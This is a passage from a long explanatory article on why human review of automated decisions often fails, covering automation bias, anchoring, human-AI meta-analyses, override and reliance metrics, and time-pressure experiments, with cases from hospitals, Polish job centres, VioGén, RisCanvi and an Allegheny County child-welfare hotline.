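# Why human review of automated decisions fails: time limits, what reviewers are shown, and whether they feel able to disagree

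## What is a human reviewer of automated decisions supposed to add?

In human review of automated decisions, software assesses a case and a person checks the result. The software, an automated decision system ("the system"), produces a score, label or recommendation that someone uses to make a decision, such as whether a patient has an infection, an insurer pays a claim or a family qualifies for a benefit. The reviewer must confirm, change or reject that output, before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, health insurers, public agencies and employers all use human review, usually expecting the reviewer to stop the system's mistakes from reaching anyone. Reviewers sometimes do this, but sometimes they only sign off on what the system produced.

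### From data to outcome

A hypothetical hospital case shows the parts of an automated decision with human review. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that has to be treated early. A patient on a surgical ward has a fast pulse, a slight fever and a raised white-cell count. An automated system takes these data from the electronic record and calculates a sepsis score of 72 out of 100. The score is above the hospital's threshold of 60, so the system sends an alert recommending antibiotics and fluids. A doctor reads the alert, may go to see the patient, and accepts or dismisses the alert. Treatment then starts or doesn't, and the patient gets better or worse.

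The threshold determines which outputs the doctor reviews. Lowering it to 40 would produce more alerts, many of them false, while raising it to 80 would produce fewer alerts but miss more patients with sepsis. At the current threshold, a patient who scores 55 triggers no alert, so nobody reviews that output, even though "no sepsis" is as much a judgement about the patient as "sepsis".

A doctor who dismisses the alert is making an override, a decision that departs from the system's output. The reasons for an override are mostly found at the bedside. The patient may have just walked back from the bathroom, which explains the pulse, or may have a failing heart, which makes large volumes of fluid risky. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (SEP-1 is an American quality measure for sepsis care) recommends that clinicians check AI outputs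 against the examination, the physiology and the course of the illness.

Some reviewers, such as a doctor checking software's recommendations, approve or reject each one before anything happens. Others supervise a stream of decisions. For example, an insurer's software pays or refuses claims by itself while an employee watches the totals, checks a sample and steps in when something looks wrong. A third kind of reviewer handles appeals, after the insurer has refused a claim and the customer has objected. Unlike the doctor, the appeal reviewer often has new documents and a stated reason to doubt the decision. However, appeals include only the cases of people who knew they could object and made the effort.

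*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as people monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does. It traces the popular phrase "human in the loop" to several traditions. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise a grave act; and in machine learning, to give feedback the model can learn from. An organisation that promises a human in the loop may mean any of these roles.

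### Why have a reviewer at all?

People usually expect a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, but a reviewer may also know things that the record lacks. Catching a misreading of the data requires skill at the task the software performs, while supplying a missing fact only requires knowing it. For example, a nurse who has just seen a patient climb out of bed can use that fact to improve on the output of a system that outperforms her on every test set.

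A human reviewer is also supposed to take responsibility for the decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, describes decision support as a way to gain the accuracy of AI while the medical professional remains responsible for diagnosis and treatment. This gives the patient someone to question, but it can also leave a doctor blamed for an output she had no real chance to examine.

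The remaining reason for human review is respect for the person affected. On this view, someone who loses a benefit or a treatment is owed the attention of a person who can listen and give reasons, even if the software would have reached the same result. European data protection law contains a right of roughly this sort, and *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* discusses its place in medicine.

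An organisation can use error rates to check whether its reviewers catch mistakes, but not whether a refused claimant got a hearing. A reviewer who never opens the file neither catches mistakes nor gives the claimant a hearing, and offers accountability only in that their name is on the form.

### Substantive review, rubber-stamping and automation bias

Review is substantive when the outcome depends on the reviewer's own reading of the case, so that reviewers change wrong outputs more often than right ones. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining the case in a way that could change the result. The two can look the same from outside, and telling them apart requires a particular kind of measurement. For example, a doctor who accepts forty alerts in a row may have checked every patient and agreed each time, or may have checked none.

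Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting the system when it is right. For example, a doctor worn down by false alarms can dismiss a true one, and can also accept a wrong output during the same shift.

Much of the thinking about overreliance on automation comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how this affected pilots. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues gave that name to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot relies on the computer's message instead of checking the dials. Pilots make an omission error when they miss a problem the computer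 didn't warn them about, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the computer, either without checking the dials or despite what they show.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier, describes a test with 80 students. Each flew a simplified simulated flight, keeping a marker on a moving target, reporting waypoints and watching gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On six other events, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, and only one student followed none.

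The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. They estimated its reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was really 94, yet they still did not check the gauges often enough.

Experienced pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

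Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) warned in *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on health care, that research on clinical decision support often overlooked the new errors such support can introduce. In the simulated prescribing experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6 per cent. As in the student cockpit, participants took the absence of an alert as reassurance, and when the software failed to give one that it should have given, they missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people working with no alerts at all.

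In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI estimate two weeks later. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but wrong AI estimates also led them to change initial judgements that were correct, at a rate of about 7 per cent.

The experiment also bears on anchoring, the tendency for a number or judgement seen early to influence later judgements, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The AI's figure weighed nearly as much in the experts' final estimates as their own earlier one. Some of that is sensible, since good independent advice deserves weight, and Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards it would generally be rational. It becomes a problem when the advice is bad and the reviewer cannot tell. Unlike automation bias,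 anchoring can affect reviewers who still examine the case carefully. A doctor may examine the patient thoroughly and still judge the risk of sepsis higher after seeing a score of 72 than after seeing a score of 45.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

If reviewers caught the system's errors and left its correct outputs alone, reviewer and system together would outperform either one alone. The broadest test of this is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier experiments. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, providing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores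 in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second effect is small by convention, but it means that an organisation that cared only about the measured performance would on average have done better to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

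Results varied widely around this average. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, the pooled loss was −0.27. In creation tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (0.46), but adding people reduced performance when the AI alone was better (−0.54). Showing people the AI's confidence or explanations of its output made no significant difference on average. More than 95 per cent of the set-ups gave the final say to a person who had received the AI's input, so the result bears directly on review. However, the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experimental set-ups may not resemble how organisations use AI.

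Later work has questioned the result in several ways but not overturned it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, on their own, showed no overall effect, which might have meant that the problem was fading. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same team, makes that less likely. It gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the larger loss doesn't prove that things have become worse. Only 171 of the comparisons included AI working alone, and AI agents did the search and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers.

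Results in health care are similar. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally helped the clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

One objection is that most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on their decisions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 original papers and found that the typical study ran for one session of about 30 cases and never told people whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers had conditions with this feedback. When participants got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When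 they got both, the estimate was positive (0.30), though its interval included zero. No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Still, reviewers who never find out how their cases turned out have little chance of learning when to distrust the system, and most of these experiments put people in that position.

### How a reviewer can make results worse

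In one experiment from the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues gave people the same interface for both tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

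When a system is usually right, a reviewer can lower its accuracy even if she is much more likely to change a wrong output than a right one. Suppose the system is right on a share *p* of yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer changes a share *c* of its wrong outputs and a share *s* of its right ones. Accuracy after review is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, which exceeds *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *ps*. For example, suppose 90 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct. A doctor who dismisses half of the ten false alerts and a tenth of the 90 true ones corrects five errors but introduces nine, so accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent. Her review was substantive by any reasonable standard, since she was five times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, but she would have had to be nine times as likely to break even.

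A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help if her mistakes fall on different cases from the system's and she can tell which cases those are. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions mathematically and finds them surprisingly strict. They depend on how the person's and the model's errors correlate as well as on how accurate each is, and current models did not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. The nurse who knows that the patient has just been walking about is well placed to help because she has information the software lacks, unlike a clerk who rereads the same fields that produced the score.

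Counting all errors equally can also mislead. A missed case of sepsis may kill the patient, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does much less harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people involved in decisions such as radiology or bail may therefore be worthwhile even where AI is more accurate on average, provided that the people do reduce the rare and very harmful errors.

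That proviso depends heavily on working conditions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can exist in name but fail in substance if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The doctor with the sepsis alert needs all three. Her time budget is the minutes or seconds that a deadline, quota or heavy workload leaves her for each case, and it determines whether she can go to the bedside. What the screen shows her, and whether she sees the score before or after forming a view, affects what she finds at the bedside. If she concludes that the system is wrong, she still has to act on that conclusion. Her job description may give her formal authority to override the system, but she may hesitate if her perceived authority is low, meaning that she expects trouble for overriding it.

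## How can anyone tell whether a review is substantive?

An organisation can easily measure how often its reviewers override the system and how long each case stays open on their screens, because the software logs both and nobody has to work out which outputs were wrong. Neither figure shows whether reviewers change wrong outputs more often than right ones.

### Three reviewers and 1,000 cases

Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no output on each of 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Three reviewers each check all the cases. Reviewer A accepts every output, while B and C each override more than 100.

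| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the 100 wrong outputs | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Overrides of the 900 right outputs | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Override rate | 0% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Errors after review | 100 | 75 | 160 |

Reviewer B misses 30 errors and introduces 45, leaving 75. Reviewer C misses 70 and introduces 90, leaving 160. A manager who saw only the override rates would see little difference between B and C, and would probably worry most about A, who leaves fewer errors than C. Like the doctor who dismissed too many true sepsis alerts, C isn't selective enough about which decisions to override when the system is right nine times in ten.

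When a system has only two possible outputs, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. B's overrides reduce errors because 61 per cent are correct, while C's increase them because 25 per cent are. An organisation can check this by following up just the hundred or so overridden cases, but it then won't know how many wrong outputs its reviewers accepted.

The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1 per cent of all outputs, they have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. Without a separate estimate of the system's error rate, though, a low override rate could mean either that reviewers are inattentive or that the system is rarely wrong.

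Time per case can rule out a substantive review but can't confirm one. Doctors at one American health insurer reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, too little time to read a file. Four minutes might be enough, but a reviewer could spend them writing up a conclusion copied from the screen. Averages also hide differences between cases. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of 55 cases and twenty minutes on each of five others averages just under two minutes, about the same as a colleague who spends two minutes on every case.

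### Override rates in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Clerks could refuse the software's choice, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The report attributes this mostly to a lack of time, but also to clerks' fear of trouble from supervisors. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

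The clerks' low override rate is poor evidence that the profiles were right. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the system used unreliable data and a wrongly applied statistical model, with a formula fitted to prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. Even so, nobody can calculate an overreliance rate from the 1 per cent figure, because there is no count of wrong profiles. The figure may also miss some disagreement. Clerks matched people's spoken answers to options on a list, so a clerk who disliked the likely result could have picked a different option without it being recorded as an override.

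Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him. An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" (no appreciable risk) to "extreme". Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the assigned level in 95 per cent of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 publication, five years before the police adopted the version of the form that the audit describes. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) says officers change about 5 per cent of ratings, but its source is the Eticas audit. More recently, officials also put acceptance at about 95 per cent, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

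Eticas notes that officers using VioGén can raise the risk level but not lower it. The 95 per cent acceptance rate therefore includes any cases in which an officer thought the rating was too high but had to leave it unchanged.

Some of the ratings that officers left unchanged were followed by serious harm. The Star reports that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk later reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had placed 55 of the women at one of those two levels. These figures don't show how many ratings officers should have raised. A rating is a forecast, and "low" may be a reasonable description of a 14 per cent risk even if the woman is later attacked. The two lowest levels also held about 87 per cent of active cases in 2021, according to the Eticas audit's figures, so many killings would fall there even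 if the ratings were informative. Judging the officers would require knowing what they could have learned about each woman at the time.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which scores inmates on 43 risk factors. Its conclusions go into the report that a judge receives when a prisoner applies for parole (Euronews, 2024). Eticas' *RisCanvi* says that in most cases people seem to accept the software's evaluation by default, but doesn't report how often they override it. Martínez Cristóbal reports error rates from a 2024 audit, in which RisCanvi's full assessment missed 72 per cent of the prisoners who posed a risk of violent reoffending, but he gives no override rate either. Anyone measuring an override rate would first have to define it, because a prison board can depart from the software's result in its proposal and the judge can then depart from that proposal.

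Prison decisions are also hard to check against outcomes. Eticas cites a small Catalan study in which 42.7 per cent of prisoners rated at medium or high risk did not reoffend on temporary release. But if a board refuses leave to a harmless prisoner because of a high score, the mistake never shows up in the data, since only prisoners who are released can prove their rating wrong.

### Measures that need a right answer

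The overreliance rate distinguishes the earlier reviewers well, since A accepted all of the wrong outputs, B 30 per cent and C 70 per cent. Calculating it requires someone to establish the right answers first, which is much easier in an experiment than in a hospital. A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score, so the rate should be reported with the underreliance rate (0 per cent for A, 5 for B and 10 for C). It also can't show that the system misled anyone, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone.

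Counting negative consultations, in which a person first judges a case correctly and then adopts the system's wrong answer, deals with that last problem. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because a common DNA test needs at least that share. Experts moved their estimates across that threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, giving up a correct judgement 38 times and a wrong one 29 times.

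The published rate of about 7 per cent is 38 negative consultations divided by all 560 estimates. Many of those estimates could not have produced one, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among the cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. The count also depends on the cut-off. If the true share is 30 per cent, an expert who moves from 26 to 24 has made a negative consultation, but one who moves from 30 to 80 has not. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

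An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors among real cases and measuring the catch rate, which is the share of planted errors that reviewers override. The false recommendations in Skitka's flight simulator were a test of this kind. The catch rate directly measures whether reviewers notice wrong outputs, but only the kinds of wrong output that someone thought to plant. It will be misleadingly high if the errors are obvious or if reviewers have learned to spot the test cases. It is also imprecise when few errors are planted. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a catch rate of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 46 to 88 per cent. Reviewers can also catch errors by overriding nearly everything, so the organisation still has to check what they do with correct outputs.

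### Weight of advice

When the output is a number, a reviewer can move part of the way towards it, and counting acceptances misses this. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 30. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20 and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure. Moving away from the advice, to 10, would give −0.25, and overshooting it, to 70, would give 1.25.

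If her initial estimate matches the advice of 60, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so her final answer can't show whether the advice influenced her. The weight can also mislead when her initial estimate is close to the advice. An expert who starts at 59, sees 60 and ends at 62 gets a weight of 3, although she barely changed her mind. Such cases are common when both the system and the reviewer are good, and the measure is of little use for them.

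Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version, which divides the size of the reviewer's move by that move plus the remaining distance to the advice:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This measure always lies between 0 and 1 and is undefined only when all three numbers are the same, but it doesn't show whether someone stopped short of the advice or went past it. If a pathologist starts at 20 and sees advice of 60, final answers of 50 and 80 both give 0.75. The experts' average was 0.51. For comparison, the paper cites research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average weight was about 0.54.

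An average weight of 0.5 may mean that every reviewer moves halfway toward the system's advice, or that half ignore it while the others copy it. The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice was good. It is more informative to compare the weight reviewers give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice. In the pathology experiment, poor AI estimates had less influence than good ones, but they still had some.

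### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed false risk scores to people deciding whether a child might be in danger. Showing them such scores on purpose would have been unethical. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment, an event that varies conditions much as an experimenter would.

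Workers at the county's hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in", meaning send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20. Two models use county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home and the chance of another call about the child. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more brings up the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can still turn the call away with a supervisor's approval.

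The fault made some database queries return zero when they should have returned a family's history. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. A few of the differences arose because records had changed in the meantime. The analysis covers 11,802 referrals and excludes those that a legal rule or an open investigation had already settled.

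Calls showing the same score had different chances of investigation depending on the recalculated score, so workers were not simply following the score on the screen. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. For calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the screen-in rate was about the same whatever score appeared, even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low.

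Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, and clearly resisted them only at the top of the scale. They screened in 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory for investigation, and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. Some families in the mistakenly labelled group may still have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't cover.

The workers had taken the tool into account. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 per cent after its introduction, but the rate for calls that met the mandatory threshold rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The workers also appear to have made good decisions when they departed from the score. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered the family services in more than half of the cases where that score was too low, against 15 per cent of the rest. As with the Catalan prisoners, there is no such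 outcome for calls that workers turned away.

A "wrong" score here means one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score could still have been a bad guide to a particular child. Workers did not have to realise that anything was broken, because the caller's account and the county's records, which they could open themselves, contained the history that the faulty score left out. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had this access, time to use it, and experience of deciding without a score. They could not test any of these explanations, because the study was retrospective and every worker had the same arrangement. It is unclear whether people hired after the score was introduced would do as well.

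### How much people rely, and how well they discriminate

Reviewers B and C rely on the system to almost the same extent, but B is much better at choosing when to rely on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to measure the two separately in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from earlier experiments in which people with AI often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet most of the individual mistakes came from following the AI when it was wrong, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

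One problem is that the usual definition of overreliance judges each decision by its outcome. Someone who follows a system that is right in 90 per cent of similar cases has decided sensibly, even if the system is wrong this time. The framework therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case.

The reliance level is the probability that someone adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own initial one. Cases of agreement don't count. The framework then uses four scores:

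- The baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies: always following the person or always following the AI.
- The benchmark, R, is what the ideal decision-maker achieves by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- The score Rᵐ is the best result the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The score B is what the real person achieved.

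The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining person and AI could add. The reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), is the share of that gain lost by relying on the AI too much or too little. The discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀), is the share lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90 per cent of the 60 routine cases and 20 per cent of the 40 unusual ones. Always following the AI gives 54 + 8 = 62 correct answers, which is the baseline. Following the AI in routine cases and the doctor in unusual ones gives 54 + 32 = 86, which is the benchmark. Suppose the doctor follows the AI in 50 routine cases and 20 unusual ones and gets 66 right. Her reliance level is 70 per cent, a little above the ideal 60. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70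 times would still get 80 right. The doctor's reliance loss is therefore 6/24, or 25 per cent of the possible gain. Her discrimination loss is larger, at 14/24, or 58 per cent, and telling her to trust the AI less would not fix it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original paper suggested that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should have used their own. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a reviewer who combined both judgements ideally would have done very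 little better than the AI alone.

The benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is different. The main method in the reanalysis lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases on which it is scored, so in effect it knows who was right. This sets a limit that no real reviewer could reach, though Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, which doesn't suit a pathologist who can settle on a figure in between. Above all, it needs the judgement the reviewer made before seeing the system's output. A hospital that shows doctors the sepsis score along with the patient's data has no record of that judgement, so it can't calculate either loss.

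## How does a time limit change what a reviewer does?

A doctor who has an hour to deal with a sepsis alert can examine the patient, look up old results and ask the nurse. If she has thirty seconds, she can only read the screen. A short time limit leaves her with less evidence of her own and can increase the influence of the system's score, because she sees the score immediately but needs time to find reasons to doubt it.

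### How a deadline favours the score

Tversky and Kahneman describe anchoring as starting from the first figure you see and adjusting away from it, usually not far enough. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on later work that treats stopping early as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. On that view, a deadline makes people stop sooner, which leaves their final judgement closer to the automated score they started from.

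A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a reviewer must decide whether an insurance claim is valid, and half of all claims are. She measures evidence as the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means the two answers are equally likely, and evidence from different sources adds up. Each second of reading adds an average of 0.1 in favour of the correct answer, but some details are misleading. After *t* seconds, her evidence for the correct answer has a mean of 0.1*t* and a standard deviation of √(0.2*t*).

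Now suppose she sees the system's output before she starts reading, and believes the system is right 85 per cent of the time. The output counts as ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 of evidence in its own favour, so she will reject it only if she finds more than 1.73 of evidence against it. When the output is wrong, finding that much takes about 17 seconds of reading on average.

| Reading time | Right answers without the output | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected if she gives the output double weight |
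|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 76% | 30% | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 89% | 70% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 96% | 89% | 77% |

When a reviewer has ten seconds, seeing a wrong output reduces her chance of answering correctly from 76 to 30 per cent. When she has a minute, her chance falls only from 96 to 89 per cent.

The last column represents anchoring. In the model that Rastogi and colleagues use, a reviewer's final odds are:

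(evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The exponents are all 1 for a reviewer who weighs everything correctly. For a reviewer anchored on the output, β is above 1, and the last column uses a β of 2.

A reviewer who weighs everything correctly still accepts 70 per cent of wrong outputs when she has only ten seconds. This is sensible if the system is right 85 per cent of the time, because she then gets 87 per cent of all cases right, compared with 76 per cent without the output. But if the system is right only 60 per cent of the time and she doesn't know it, she gets 70 per cent right and would do better without it. More time reduces the harm from this mistake, because after a minute her own evidence usually outweighs the output.

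Rastogi and colleagues tested how time affected 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a course. For each student, the workers saw ten facts, such as absences and past failures, and an AI's prediction. They had first practised on 15 students and learned the right answers. The researchers told them the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but only 58 per cent of the predictions shown in the main test were right, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and could not move on early.

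The workers rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per extra second, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. The workers disagreed with about 10 per cent of the other predictions, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues take this to mean that the workers knew no more than the AI about those students, in which case extra time would have helped little.

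### A timer on a logic puzzle

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) ran a more detailed test in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, such as one allowing tranquillisers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Some symptoms were not listed, and participants had to work them out from other rules. The best medicine accounted for the most listed symptoms and earned one point, while a second, acceptable medicine earned half a point.

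The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, for an average score of 0.70. It also named an inferred symptom that supported its recommendation. One group of participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle (the score-first order). A second group answered alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer (the judgement-first order). A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of these three arrangements.

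Under time pressure, participants saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien. The timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. Participants could still answer after the timer reached zero, so the minute was only a recommendation. In the judgement-first order, they then had another 20 seconds, also a recommendation, to reconsider.

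In the first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Overreliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's answer. In the score-first order, it was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason the difference was small may be that people kept habits they had formed under time pressure. Those who started without timers worked faster in their next shift without timers, which came after a shift with them.

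The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 participants a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them.

| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Score-first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
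| Judgement-first | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In the score-first order, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The rise in the judgement-first order was smaller and could be due to chance. Under time pressure, score-first participants were faster than judgement-first participants and relied more on bad recommendations. Without timers, the two groups did not clearly differ on either measure.

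Time pressure makes people worse at the puzzles even without an AI, so some participants may have matched a bad recommendation by making the same mistake themselves. But judgement-first participants were also under time pressure, and their overreliance was 15 points lower than that of score-first participants. Seeing the recommendation at the start therefore seems to have increased overreliance beyond any effect of time pressure alone.

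The extra overreliance lowered the average score only slightly. Score-first participants' average fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, because the recommendation they followed was usually good and even a second-best one earned half a point. The average for people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy and speed would think its reviewers were coping well with the timer, even though they were now accepting more than half of the AI's bad recommendations.

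Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less, and found that people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the last ten. In the mixed group, under time pressure, people who overrelied more got 55 per cent on hard puzzles in the score-first order and 70 per cent in the judgement-first order, which took longer. The others did about equally well in both orders. This analysis was exploratory, so the result would need testing in another experiment before being used to assign reviewers.

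### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The puzzles required no expertise and had no consequences for patients. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on a real clinical task. The 28 experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images, both when they worked alone and when they returned two weeks later to work with the AI. The image blurred three-quarters of the way through the countdown, but the experts could still enter an estimate after time ran out.

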